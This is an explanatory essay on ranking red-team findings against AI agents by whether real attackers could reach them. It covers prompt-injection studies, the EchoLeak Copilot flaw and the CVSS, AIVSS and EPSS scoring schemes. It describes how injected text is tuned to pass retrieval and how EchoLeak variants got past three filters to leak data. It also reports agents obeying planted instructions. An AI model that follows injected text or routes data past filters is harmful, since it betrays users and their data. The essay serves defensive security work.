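# Weighting AI red-team findings by whether an attacker could actually reach them

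## Red-team findings on AI agents and what it means to reach them

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to learn how it fails. Companies that build AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, can now automate these attacks, which produces a long list of failures to prioritize. They can rank each failure by how bad it would be and by whether an attacker outside the laboratory could cause it. Security researchers disagree on how much the second criterion should count.

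### Agents, injections and findings

An agent carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that let it search the web, read a mailbox, run code or move money. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a test suite for agents, describes each step. The software around the model assembles a context from the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and whatever the tools have returned so far. The model reads this context and proposes either a reply or a tool call. A gate then allows the call, holds it for a human to review, or blocks it. If the call runs, its output joins the context and the next step begins.

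An email or web page that an agent reads is added to the context as text, alongside the user's request, and the model may mistake a sentence in it for an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure to separate instructions from content "instruction boundary collapse". Text that exploits it is a prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In an indirect injection, as Microsoft (2025) defines it, the attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's assistant processes. Agents are especially vulnerable to indirect injection because they read so much text written by strangers.

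Automated red teaming uses software, often another model, to search a system for inputs that make it fail. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), for example, describes a "researcher" model with four helpers that looks for weaknesses in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The paper argues for automation because every update to a deployed agent changes how attacks lead to harm, so a fixed set of tests becomes outdated.

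What comes out of such a search is a finding: one recorded failure, with the input, the conditions under which the tester gave it, and what the system did. For each test case Zhao and colleagues keep the full trace of the episode, the tool calls that the agent proposed and those that ran, the tools' outputs and the final reply. They count an attack as a success only if

Success = A × M,

where A is 1 if the injected text changed the agent's course and 0 if not, and M is 1 if the attacker's concrete goal came about. An agent that botches its task for unrelated reasons scores A = 0. One that starts on the attacker's errand but never finishes it scores M = 0. Where the goal leaves a mark in the world, such as a sent email or a transfer of money, they also check for the mark. Microsoft draws a similar line in its own triage: an injection that merely sways a model's answer is not yet a vulnerability,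 and becomes one when it has a security impact on the user.

Sorting findings takes work. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared penetration testers, who break into systems for a living, working with and without language models. The assisted group submitted 411 candidate findings and the unassisted group 139. Expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of the assisted group's findings, which still left about 300. The study covered human testers attacking ordinary systems, so its figures do not apply directly to agents, but there is even less reason to expect an automated search to stop at a manageable number.

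### What the test harness supplies

A test harness is the software that runs the test. It starts the agent, simulates the user, plants the hostile text and records the outcome. It also tends to give the attacker things that a real attacker would have to find a way to get.

Red-team tests most often help the attacker by placing the hostile text in the model's context. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, observe that most earlier evaluations used an "idealized lab setting" in which the model was sure to read the hostile text. In one such test, the user asks the agent to answer the latest email, which is the attack. In another, the collection of documents that the agent searches contains a single hostile text. Chang and colleagues instead put injected text into 11 standard search collections and asked natural questions, and the search step never returned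 it. When they tuned the text to resemble a target question, at a cost of as little as 21 US cents per question, the search step returned it almost every time. The earlier tests had therefore skipped a step that blocks untuned text but rarely blocks text tuned by an attacker who can guess roughly what the user will ask.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of starting an agent directly on the page that contains the injection. They tested agents that operate a computer through its screen on the same 50 tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent started on that page. In the other, it started from the user's request and had to navigate on its own.

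| Agent | Success when placed at the injection | Success when starting from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, safety checks waved through | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 100% | 50% |

These rates are high because Liao and colleagues picked the 50 tasks on which attacks had worked best. Across their full set of 864 tasks, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time when Operator started at the injection. The differences between conditions are more useful than the rates themselves. Every rate fell by at least half when the agent had to start from the beginning of the task. Ignoring the safety checks, as an inattentive user might, doubled Operator's rate in one setting and quadrupled it in the other.

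They also checked by hand where the attacks failed in the end-to-end runs. With its checks approved, Operator failed to reach the right page in 11 of 50 runs, ignored the injection in 16 and failed to complete the attacker's task in 2. Newer agents reached the page more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to find it 15 times, Claude Opus 4.5 twice in 46 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never. Some of the protection in the right-hand column therefore came from poor navigation, and it disappeared when the vendor released a better model.

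Tests can also give attackers advantages that are easier to overlook. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) grants the attacker full knowledge of the agent's design, including its prompt templates, and in one setting the user's exact task and the names of the files involved. Cryptographers make the same kind of assumption to test whether a defence holds in the worst case, but it is a poor guide to how often an outsider gets through. Retries also raise the measured success rate. In their main benchmark, Liao and colleagues ran each attack three times and counted it as a success if any run worked. An attack that succeeds one time in five would pass that test about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49), if the runs are independent. The tools, the prompt and the number of steps allowed affect the result too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)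 says that the score in its own hacking tests, where the model could issue up to 1,000 commands, depends as much on the harness as on the model. The model tested may also differ from the one in use. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Claude Code and Codex ran on models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

Results from a harness are not always exaggerated. Zhao and colleagues built theirs on a real virtual machine with live test accounts for email and chat, because simulations can miss failures that depend on who really sent a message or on what an earlier session left behind. Across five models, between 10.7% and 29.6% of their attacks succeeded. Instructions that a stranger posted in a group chat, which a simpler simulation could easily have left out, worked every time.

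### What the attacker has to bring about

A finding's vulnerable state is the situation a system must be in for the failure to occur. Reachability is whether, and with what probability, an attacker can bring a deployed system into that state from where the attacker starts. For an indirect injection, reachability breaks down into five conditions.

1. The attacker has access to an input channel. This is often the easy part. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the attacker needs no contact with the user's conversation, only the ability to place content somewhere that the agent will look: a web page, an email, a document, a database record. But the access has to be realistic. Liao and colleagues let their attacker write only where a site's visitors normally can, in comments, messages and shared files, and they criticise earlier studies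 that gave the attacker the whole page.

2. The agent reads the content. An attacker who plants text cannot control whether or when an agent comes across it, as *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes of its own test cases.

3. The model complies. Reading is not obeying. Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026), in *SearchInject*, followed up 104 cases in which they let a model generate answers, and could not confirm a single hijack even without a defence. Claude Opus 4.6, in the runs that Liao and colleagues inspected, recognised the injection as hostile in 25 cases out of 50 and carried on with the user's task.

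4. The agent has the tool and the permission that the instruction calls for. An assistant that cannot send mail cannot send the attacker's mail, and one that can open only public files has no secrets to give away.

5. No filter or approval step stops the action. Such steps can sit anywhere along the way: before the text gets to the model, between the model and its tools, or on the way out. Of the 50 end-to-end attacks on Operator with its checks working, a safety check ended 30 and a request for the user's permission ended 3.

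All five conditions must hold in the same session, so a finding is at most as reachable as its least likely condition. A typical harness result establishes only compliance, because the tester has arranged the other four conditions by hand. Even the compliance is provisional, since a model that obeys a text on its own in a short context may not obey it in a long context full of other material. *Beyond Instruction Override* acknowledges that each of its attacks is fitted to the tools and records of one simulated environment and would need redesigning for a real deployment.

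### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows the conditions in a commercial product. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and passing the most relevant pieces to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at the security start-up Aim Security found that an outsider's email could make Copilot leak confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

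Access to a channel cost the attacker nothing. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone at all could send an employee an email.

Getting Copilot to read the email was less certain, and accounts differ on how it happened. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans the user's mail in the background. Ravia says Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked a question that it seemed relevant to. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic study of the case, likewise assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. So "zero-click" is accurate in that the victim never had to open or click anything, but someone did have to ask Copilot a suitable question. The researchers wrote their email to seem relevant to many everyday subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for various topics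 but doesn't say how often, so there is no figure for the least certain step in the attack.

The model then complied, and its answer did not mention the email. Copilot had permission to read whatever the employee could read. It had no tool for sending data out of the company, but the chat window automatically loaded images from the web, which provided a way to do so.

The attack had to get past three filters: a classifier meant to catch injections before they reached the model, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. Each stopped the obvious form of the attack but missed a variant. There was no approval step. Ravia describes the work as a series of improvements. An early version needed the victim to click a link, a later one needed the victim to have accepted an invitation, and the last needed neither. Someone recording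 the early version as a finding could fairly have marked it as hard to reach, but that rating would have been wrong once the researchers improved the attack.

Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found more problems in May, and fixed the flaw on its own servers before the public announcement on June 11. Its spokesperson told Goldman that Aim had reported the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also said there was no evidence that real attackers had used the flaw. Aim knew of no affected customers.

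The published record of the case helps distinguish four ideas that people often confuse. Severity is how bad a weakness is in itself. On CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. They disagreed about whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could alter data as well as read it. Exploitability, in CVSS, is how easy a weakness is to use once its conditions are met. Both gave EchoLeak the maximum exploitability score of 3.9, because the attack came over the network and needed no special conditions, no account and no action by the victim. That score did not reflect the need for Copilot to retrieve the email.

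Likelihood of exploitation is a separate question. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the announcement. On November 16, 2026, EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, put the figure at 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of catalogued vulnerabilities. Microsoft had closed the hole for every customer at once about eighteen months earlier.

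Risk combines the probability of harm with its size. Both depend on the deployment, so no public record can include it. Before the flaw was fixed, its severity score was 9.3 both for a law firm whose Copilot could read every client's file and for a bakery whose Copilot could read the staff rota.

There are five competing approaches to prioritizing findings like these. The first is to score severity and assume the attacker can reach the weakness. The second is to rank weaknesses by what attackers have actually exploited. The third is to trace the attacker's path and estimate its probability, the fourth is to sort findings with decision rules instead of numbers, and the fifth is to assume the injection succeeds and limit what it can reach. The approaches differ on three questions: whether a red team's success rate predicts a real attacker's, whether the scores put the right findings first,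 and how long an unreachable finding stays unreachable.

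## First view: score severity and assume the attacker gets there

The most common way to rank software weaknesses is to score how bad each one would be if exploited, without considering whether an attacker could reach it. CVSS, the scale on which Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, works like this. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns the scale. Its base metrics describe the weakness itself, its threat metrics describe what attackers have done with it, and its environmental metrics describe where the software runs. A full score uses all three, but vendors usually publish a score from the base metrics alone.

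The base score is a worst case by design. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the current specification, scorers assume that the attacker knows the weakness perfectly. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, they also assume that the target has that configuration. The scored examples that accompany FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* include a flaw in the MySQL database that attackers can exploit only on servers that copy their data to other servers. The scorers assume that the target is such a server. Scoring an agent the same way would mean assuming that the attacker has whatever tools and permissions the attack needs.

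### Why assume the worst

Somebody has to rate a weakness before anyone knows where the affected product will be used. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from January 2026, gives the example of a piece of network equipment that might sit in a high-security government facility or provide public Wi-Fi at a music festival. Its vendor can't publish a single score that fits both settings.

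The problem is worse for software libraries, the components that programmers build into their own products. FIRST (2019) gives the example of a library that converts images. The scorer should assume that some program will pass it unchecked images from strangers over a network and run it with high privileges. Each product's maker then rescores the flaw for that product. If the product opens only local files, the attack vector becomes local. If it never calls the faulty function, the score is 0. A language model that thousands of developers connect to their own tools is much like the library. The red team that tests the model can describe what the failure would do, but only the developers can say whether an outsider could cause it in their product.

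A score that ignores the deployment also means the same thing to everyone, so others can base rules on it. Under the payment card industry's security standard, which adopted CVSS in 2007, merchants must show that none of their systems has a weakness scoring 4.0 or more. An auditor can check that, but it would be much harder if every merchant first discounted the score by its own estimate of how likely an attack was.

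Such estimates are also easy to skew. The people who know a deployment best are often those who would have to fix it, so they have a reason to believe that no attacker could get that far. Even a fair estimate can go out of date, as it would have with the early version of EchoLeak. A worst-case score would have changed little over the same period, as the formula below shows.

CVSS scorers assume that the attacker reaches the weakness itself, but they need a reason to assume anything further. Suppose a flaw lets an outsider read a web server's administrator password. FIRST's guidance says to count only the loss of the password, which gives a score of 7.5, because nobody has shown that the outsider can reach a page where the password works. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine, they can plainly log in again as the administrator, so the scorer also counts the takeover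 and the score is 7.8.

### The exploitability metrics

Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, describe version 3.1 as the most widely accepted version of CVSS. Its exploitability formula multiplies four metrics by a constant:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The scorer picks a value for each metric, and each value has a fixed weight.

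- Attack vector is how close the attacker has to be. The values are network (0.85), adjacent network, such as the same office Wi-Fi (0.62), local (0.55) and physical (0.20). A booby-trapped document that a user opens in a vulnerable word processor counts as local, however it arrived. If the program that receives the hostile data is itself the vulnerable one, as with an agent that fetches a web page, the value is network.
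- Attack complexity covers conditions beyond the attacker's control that have to hold for the attack to work. It is low (0.77) or high (0.44).
- Privileges required is the access an attacker needs beforehand: none (0.85), low, such as an ordinary user account (0.62), or high, such as an administrator's (0.27). The last two weights rise to 0.68 and 0.50 if the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS 3.1 calls a change of scope.
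- User interaction records whether someone other than the attacker has to take part. It is none (0.85) or required (0.62).

EchoLeak got the most severe value on all four:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

CVSS rounds this to 3.9. The scorer then works out the impact from the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and availability. The US National Vulnerability Database counted only a total loss of confidentiality, for an impact of 3.60. Adding 3.89 gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft also counted some loss of integrity and a change of scope, which raised the impact to 4.72 and added a multiplier of 1.08. Its score was therefore (4.72 + 3.89) × 1.08, or 9.3 after rounding up.

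The same formula can be applied to the early version of the attack, which required a click. That requirement lowers the user interaction weight to 0.62 and exploitability to 2.84, so Microsoft's score would have been 8.2. That is still "High" (7.0 to 8.9), one band below "Critical", and anyone ranking findings by that score would have kept this one near the top of the list.

The same arithmetic also has a drawback. CVSS adds exploitability to impact, so an attack that is almost impossible to carry out keeps nearly all of its impact score, even though risk approaches zero as the probability of harm does. A weakness that an attacker can use only with physical access, under difficult conditions, with an administrator's account and with a user's help has an exploitability of 0.12. If the damage would be total, its impact is 5.87 and it scores 6.0, in the middle of the scale.

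Chains of weaknesses show this even more clearly. FIRST gives an example in which one weakness lets an outsider run code with limited effect if a user cooperates (a score of 6.3), and another lets someone already on the machine take it over (7.8). To score the chain, the scorer may combine the easier entry of the first with the worse damage of the second, which gives 8.8. The attacker has to succeed twice, so the chain can't be more likely to work than either step, yet it scores higher than both. The higher score is sensible as a measure of how bad the outcome would be, but it would be badly wrong as a measure of how likely the outcome is.

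### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, dropped the formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and turned their ranking into a table of scores, with small adjustments within each group.

It also split attack complexity in two. Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to defeat, such as the random arrangement of a program's memory. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions the attack depends on that nobody created for security. FIRST's example is a race condition, where the attacker has to act at a brief moment and may need many attempts. Copilot's retrieval of the hostile email looks like such a requirement. But the metric has only two values, "none" and "present", so a condition that holds every other day counts the same as one that holds once a year.

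User interaction now has three values, because FIRST split "required" into passive and active. Passive interaction is something a user does during ordinary work, such as visiting a page that an attacker has altered. Active interaction is a deliberate step, such as dismissing a security warning. EchoLeak needed an employee to ask a routine question, which seems to count as passive. FIRST also retired scope and had scorers rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems.

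Version 4.0 keeps a single threat metric, exploit maturity, which can be "attacked", "proof-of-concept" or "unreported". A user who leaves it blank gets the score for "attacked". Three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits, according to FIRST's implementation guide, so leaving the metric blank overstates the threat for most weaknesses.

The environmental metrics account for reachability by letting users override any base metric with a value that fits their own network. If the vendor chose "network" as the attack vector but the device sits behind a firewall, the user can change it to "adjacent". The FIRST guide shows a series of such changes for one weakness, each added to those before it.

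| What the user knows about the deployment | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the vendor's base score) | 9.3 |
| A firewall protects the system | 8.7 |
| An intrusion prevention system recognises the attack | 7.7 |
| The system runs only some of the time | 7.7 |
| Only administrators can use the system | 7.3 |
| A proof of concept exists, but no reported attacks | 6.4 |

The firewall lowers the score by 0.6. If the system could be reached only from its own console, the score would be 8.6, barely lower. Running the system only part of the time does not lower the score, because version 4.0 combines attack complexity and attack requirements into just two levels, and the intrusion prevention system had already moved the weakness into the lower one. The guide's writers acknowledge partway through that they "have not seen a meaningful drop".

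The score drops further in another example, where the attacker also needs a user to take a deliberate step and other safeguards limit the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It falls to 1.0, or to 0.1 if nobody has reported an exploit. So someone with enough evidence can move a weakness from one end of the scale to the other, but has to find and document half a dozen separate facts.

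### Severity or risk?

In its 2019 revision of CVSS, FIRST responded to concerns that people were using the base score as a measure of risk. It added a statement that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk", and recommended a fuller assessment that includes exposure and threat.

Some of the most persistent criticism has come from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a vulnerability research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Art Manion, who managed its vulnerability analysis and had helped develop CVSS, ranked the components of risk by importance: first the loss an attack would cause, then the threat of an attack, and last the vulnerability. Base scores describe only the vulnerability, and in *Desperately Seeking Severity*, Manion (2017) called them "nearly irrelevant" to risk.

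Manion thought the threat metrics of the time were broken. They multiplied the score by 1.0 both when attackers had a fully working exploit and when the user entered nothing, so the scale could not separate the few weaknesses under attack from nearly all the others. The multiplier for a proof of concept was 0.94. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let anyone on the internet read the memory of a large share of the world's secure web servers, had a base score of 5.0 under version 2 and reached only 6.4 with every metric filled in. Version 3 raised the base score to 7.5.

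Manion and four CERT/CC colleagues, led by Jonathan Spring, took the criticism further in a 2018 white paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*. They argued that people wrongly use a severity score to set priorities, and that the formula behind it has no formal or empirical justification. The formula's inputs are ranked categories. "High" is worse than "low", but nothing establishes how much worse, so it is unclear what multiplying them means. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) brought the argument to a wider professional readership. Version 4.0 partly answers the objection to the formula by basing its scores on experts' direct comparisons of whole combinations of inputs, but the spacing between the scores is still a convention.

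Defenders of CVSS reply that the fault lies with its users. In Dailydave's *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), a mailing list discussion of the white paper, one contributor complained that government staff used CVSS "in a vacuum" when it was only one element of an organisation's risk. The contributor saw this as a failure of basic vulnerability management rather than a fault in the scale. FIRST's 2026 guide makes the same case at length. It says customers should not run a vulnerability programme on base scores alone, and it treats the threat and environmental metrics as the normal next steps.

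Manion's own slides contain some of the best evidence for the defence. The base metrics put 47% of the weaknesses that CERT/CC scored under version 2 in the "High" band, then the top one. Adding the threat metrics cut that to 27%, and adding the environmental metrics cut it to 8%. The share rated "Low" rose from 8% to 62%. A team that used all three sets of metrics would have had far fewer urgent items.

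Few teams can do so. The National Vulnerability Database, from which many organisations take their scores, supplies only base metrics, so the organisation has to provide the exposure data itself. Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* reports the view of a threat researcher at the security company Qualys that the environmental metric is impossible to calculate without an up-to-date database of the organisation's systems. Users who lack one get the worst case by default. The defenders are right that CVSS has a place to record reachability, but the critics describe practice more accurately. Even when a user records a decisive fact, such as that a system can be reached only from its console, the score can stay in the "High" band.

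### AIVSS: the same approach for agents

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security flaws, has built a scoring system for agents on top of CVSS. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current version to March 19, 2026, and the security vendor Spektion (2026) reports that the system was still at 0.8 in the middle of the year.

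The idea behind AIVSS is that an agent makes an ordinary flaw worse. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor. AIVSS therefore uses the CVSS 4.0 score as a minimum and raises it according to what the agent can do. The assessor rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. The table's right-hand column gives OWASP's ratings for its first worked example, in which an attacker feeds instructions to an internet-facing agent that can run code on a company's internal systems.

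| Factor | What earns a full point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human sign-off | 1 |
| Tools | Broad, high-authority tools | 1 |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive plans and tool use | 1 |
| Context | Wide range of signals drives its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
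| Persistence | Memory lasts from one session to the next | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions while running | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 1 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.5 |

The total is 9.0. The rest is arithmetic:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

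The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the weakness, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The assessor rounds the result to the nearest tenth.

An assessor who knows nothing about threats or defences should use factors of 0.97 and 1.00 respectively, which are close to the worst case. OWASP reasons that a prompt injection is usually plain language, so nobody has to compile it or adapt it to a particular machine, and that attackers' own AI systems can turn a description into a working attack. The last point is a claim about how soon attacks appear, and it deserves separate scrutiny. OWASP also argues that the defences around agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or untested, so an assessor who wants a lower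 defence factor must show that the defences work under realistic conditions. That factor stops at 0.67 because OWASP judges that no defence can fully anticipate how an agent will behave. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional figure that the designers agreed on by consensus, and expects to revise it as organisations report results.

In the tool-misuse example, CVSS gives 9.4, which is 0.6 below the maximum. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, which raises the score to 9.9. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

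| Assumption | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 9.9 | Critical |
| Attackers already use the weakness | 9.9 | Critical |
| No known exploit | 9.7 | Critical |
| Partial mitigation | 8.2 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 6.6 | Medium |

Whether anyone has exploited the weakness changes the score by only 0.2, while strong mitigation lowers it by two bands. The threat multiplier has little effect because it applies only to the uplift, and a weakness with a high CVSS score has little room for uplift. If a finding has a CVSS score of 9.0 or more, threat information can't move it out of "Critical".

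The multiplier matters more at the bottom of the scale. OWASP's mildest example is an attacker who gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. CVSS rates this 2.1, the factors add up to 6.5, and AIVSS comes to 7.1. With no known exploit, the AIVSS score would be 4.7. When the uplift is larger than the original score, as it is here, OWASP sensibly attributes the danger to how the organisation has deployed the agent. It recommends cutting back the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the flaw itself.

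AIVSS loses one of the attractions of CVSS, because nobody can rate its ten factors without knowing the deployment. In return, the factors mostly add information about damage. They bear directly on two of the five conditions for an indirect injection to succeed: whether the agent has the necessary tools and whether a human has to approve the action. None of them records whether an attacker can write to something the agent reads, or whether the agent will read it. Non-determinism even raises the score, although an attack on an unpredictable agent may well fail more often. The formula contains no probability, even though OWASP writes that agents call for a shift from "exploitability" to "probability".

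The uplift also offsets the part of CVSS that reflects difficulty. When CVSS lowers a score because an attack is hard to carry out, the gap between that score and 10 widens, and the uplift restores most of the gap. In another of OWASP's examples, an insider with high privileges poisons the document store that a public relations agent relies on. The CVSS score is 5.8, partly because the attack is complex and requires those privileges and access to the internal network. The uplift restores almost three-quarters of the missing 4.2 points, for a score of 8.9. With the factor ratings from the tool-misuse example, two findings one point apart on CVSS end up about an eighth of a point apart on AIVSS.

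Strong mitigation is the only setting that lets an assessor record that the attacker is blocked, and it lowers the score by at most a third. A flaw that CVSS rates 9.4 can't fall below 6.3, even in a product where no outsider could trigger it. Under FIRST's guidance for libraries, by contrast, a flaw that a product never exposes scores 0.

OWASP cautions that the scores rank findings but do not measure the distances between them. It advises assessors to treat all scores within a band as equal, and it is drafting a decision tree for use alongside the scores. In OWASP's ten worked examples, however, the AIVSS bands do little to separate the findings. The examples' CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated "Critical", three "High", three "Medium" and one "Low". Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated "Critical" and three "High", so a team with all ten findings would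 have seven tied for first place.

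## Second view: rank by what attackers are seen to exploit

A team with seven findings tied for first place could break the tie by looking at what attackers do. Attackers ignore most known weaknesses, so a team that knew which ones they use could fix those first.

### Why follow the attackers

The argument starts from companies' lack of staff to fix every vulnerability. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite a study of hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities each month, and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. Their own data, covering six and a half years to the end of 2022, showed attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. In principle, then, companies can fix everything that attackers use. But Mell and Spring (2025) observe in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*,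 a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, that nobody can tell how far the vulnerabilities companies fix overlap with those attackers use.

More recent counts give smaller shares. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, identified 495 newly exploited CVEs in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months. The ratio has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 because the number of published CVEs grew much faster than the number of exploited ones. About three in ten of the 495 were more than a year old when evidence of exploitation appeared, so the ratio doesn't measure the share of new CVEs that attackers will ever use. Rapid7, another security vendor, counted 8,539 new CVEs with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more and 40 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026. Both companies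 sell help with identifying the few dangerous vulnerabilities, so they have an interest in showing that most are not exploited, but every count puts the exploited share below 10%.

An observed attack is also unusually direct evidence of reachability. Mell and Spring point out that it shows attackers can reach the weakness in a real environment, which a laboratory test can't. If investigators confirmed that someone had stolen data through an email planted for an agent, that would establish all five conditions for an indirect injection, at least for that deployment.

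Severity scores are a weak substitute for this kind of evidence. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) examined the CVSS score with a method that medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. A case-control study of this kind compares vulnerabilities that attackers exploited (the cases) with randomly selected vulnerabilities that have similar characteristics (the controls). If a high score predicted exploitation well, it would be much more common among the cases, as smoking was among the cancer patients. Jacobs and colleagues list the study among several that found CVSS poorly separates exploited vulnerabilities from the rest.

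Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives figures for a rule that many organisations could follow, fixing everything that scores 7 or more. The rule selects 50.7% of about 239,000 scored CVEs and catches 74.6% of those that attackers targeted in the following 30 days. A random selection of the same size would have caught about half, so the score carries some information. But only about 6% of the selected CVEs were targeted, compared with about 4% for a random selection, calculated from the same figures.

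### How EPSS works

A special interest group at FIRST has been developing EPSS, the 30-day forecast of exploitation, since 2020. Empirical Security, a company whose staff helped create the system, now generates the scores that FIRST publishes.

The model learns from a record of past attacks. For version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, the record came from four organisations with sensors around the world. Some sensors are intrusion detection systems on customers' networks and machines, and others are honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. For each CVE and each day, the record holds a 1 if any source reported an attempt to exploit it and a 0 otherwise. By the end of 2022 it held 6.4 million 1s.

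The designers then gathered 1,477 facts about each CVE.

| Kind of fact | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| Which vendor makes the affected product | 1,096 |
| Type of weakness | 188 |
| Terms in the description, such as "code execution" | 147 |
| Number and kind of references in public databases | 17 |
| CVSS base metrics | 15 |
| Whether particular attack tools or scanners cover it | 4 |
| Whether exploit code is public | 3 |
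| Whether it appears on certain public lists | 3 |
| Recent mentions on Twitter | 3 |
| Days since publication | 1 |

A machine learning method called XGBoost searches for combinations of these facts that tended to come before attacks. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier trees. The finished model uses the facts about any CVE to estimate the probability that it will be attacked.

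The system recalculates scores every day, so a score can rise soon after someone publishes working exploit code, while a CVSS base score would not change. The 30-day target came from users. Version 1 predicted exploitation during the first year after publication, but the security teams in the group plan one round of patches at a time and had little use for such a long forecast.

The current version, version 5, was announced for release on June 15, 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scores all of the more than 318,000 published CVEs, recognises dangerous exploit code better than version 4 did, and gives probabilities closer to the rates at which attacks occur. Version 4 had already added malware and detections on individual computers to the record of attacks. How well EPSS performs depends on how its forecasts are tested. Empirical Security reports large gains over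 severity scores, but Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, found that EPSS rarely gave vulnerabilities a high probability before their exploitation became publicly known.

EPSS counts exploitation attempts, whether or not they succeed. If a scanner fires an old exploit at a million servers whose owners fixed the flaw years ago, the sensors still record exploitation activity. This helps explain why EPSS has evidence of activity against some 12,000 vulnerabilities a month while VulnCheck adds 495 in half a year. Another reason is that EPSS counts the same long-popular vulnerabilities again every month. A high EPSS score is therefore good evidence that attackers are interested in a weakness, but weaker evidence that they can reach it in a particular system.

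### The KEV catalogue

The KEV catalogue is simpler, because it lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. CISA set it up in 2021, along with a directive requiring US federal agencies to fix everything on it by set deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. To be listed, a vulnerability needs a CVE number, evidence of exploitation, relevance to government systems or critical infrastructure, and an available remedy, such as a patch or workaround. Entries normally stay on the list permanently. In December 2024 the catalogue held 1,228 of about 260,000 CVEs, or 0.5%.

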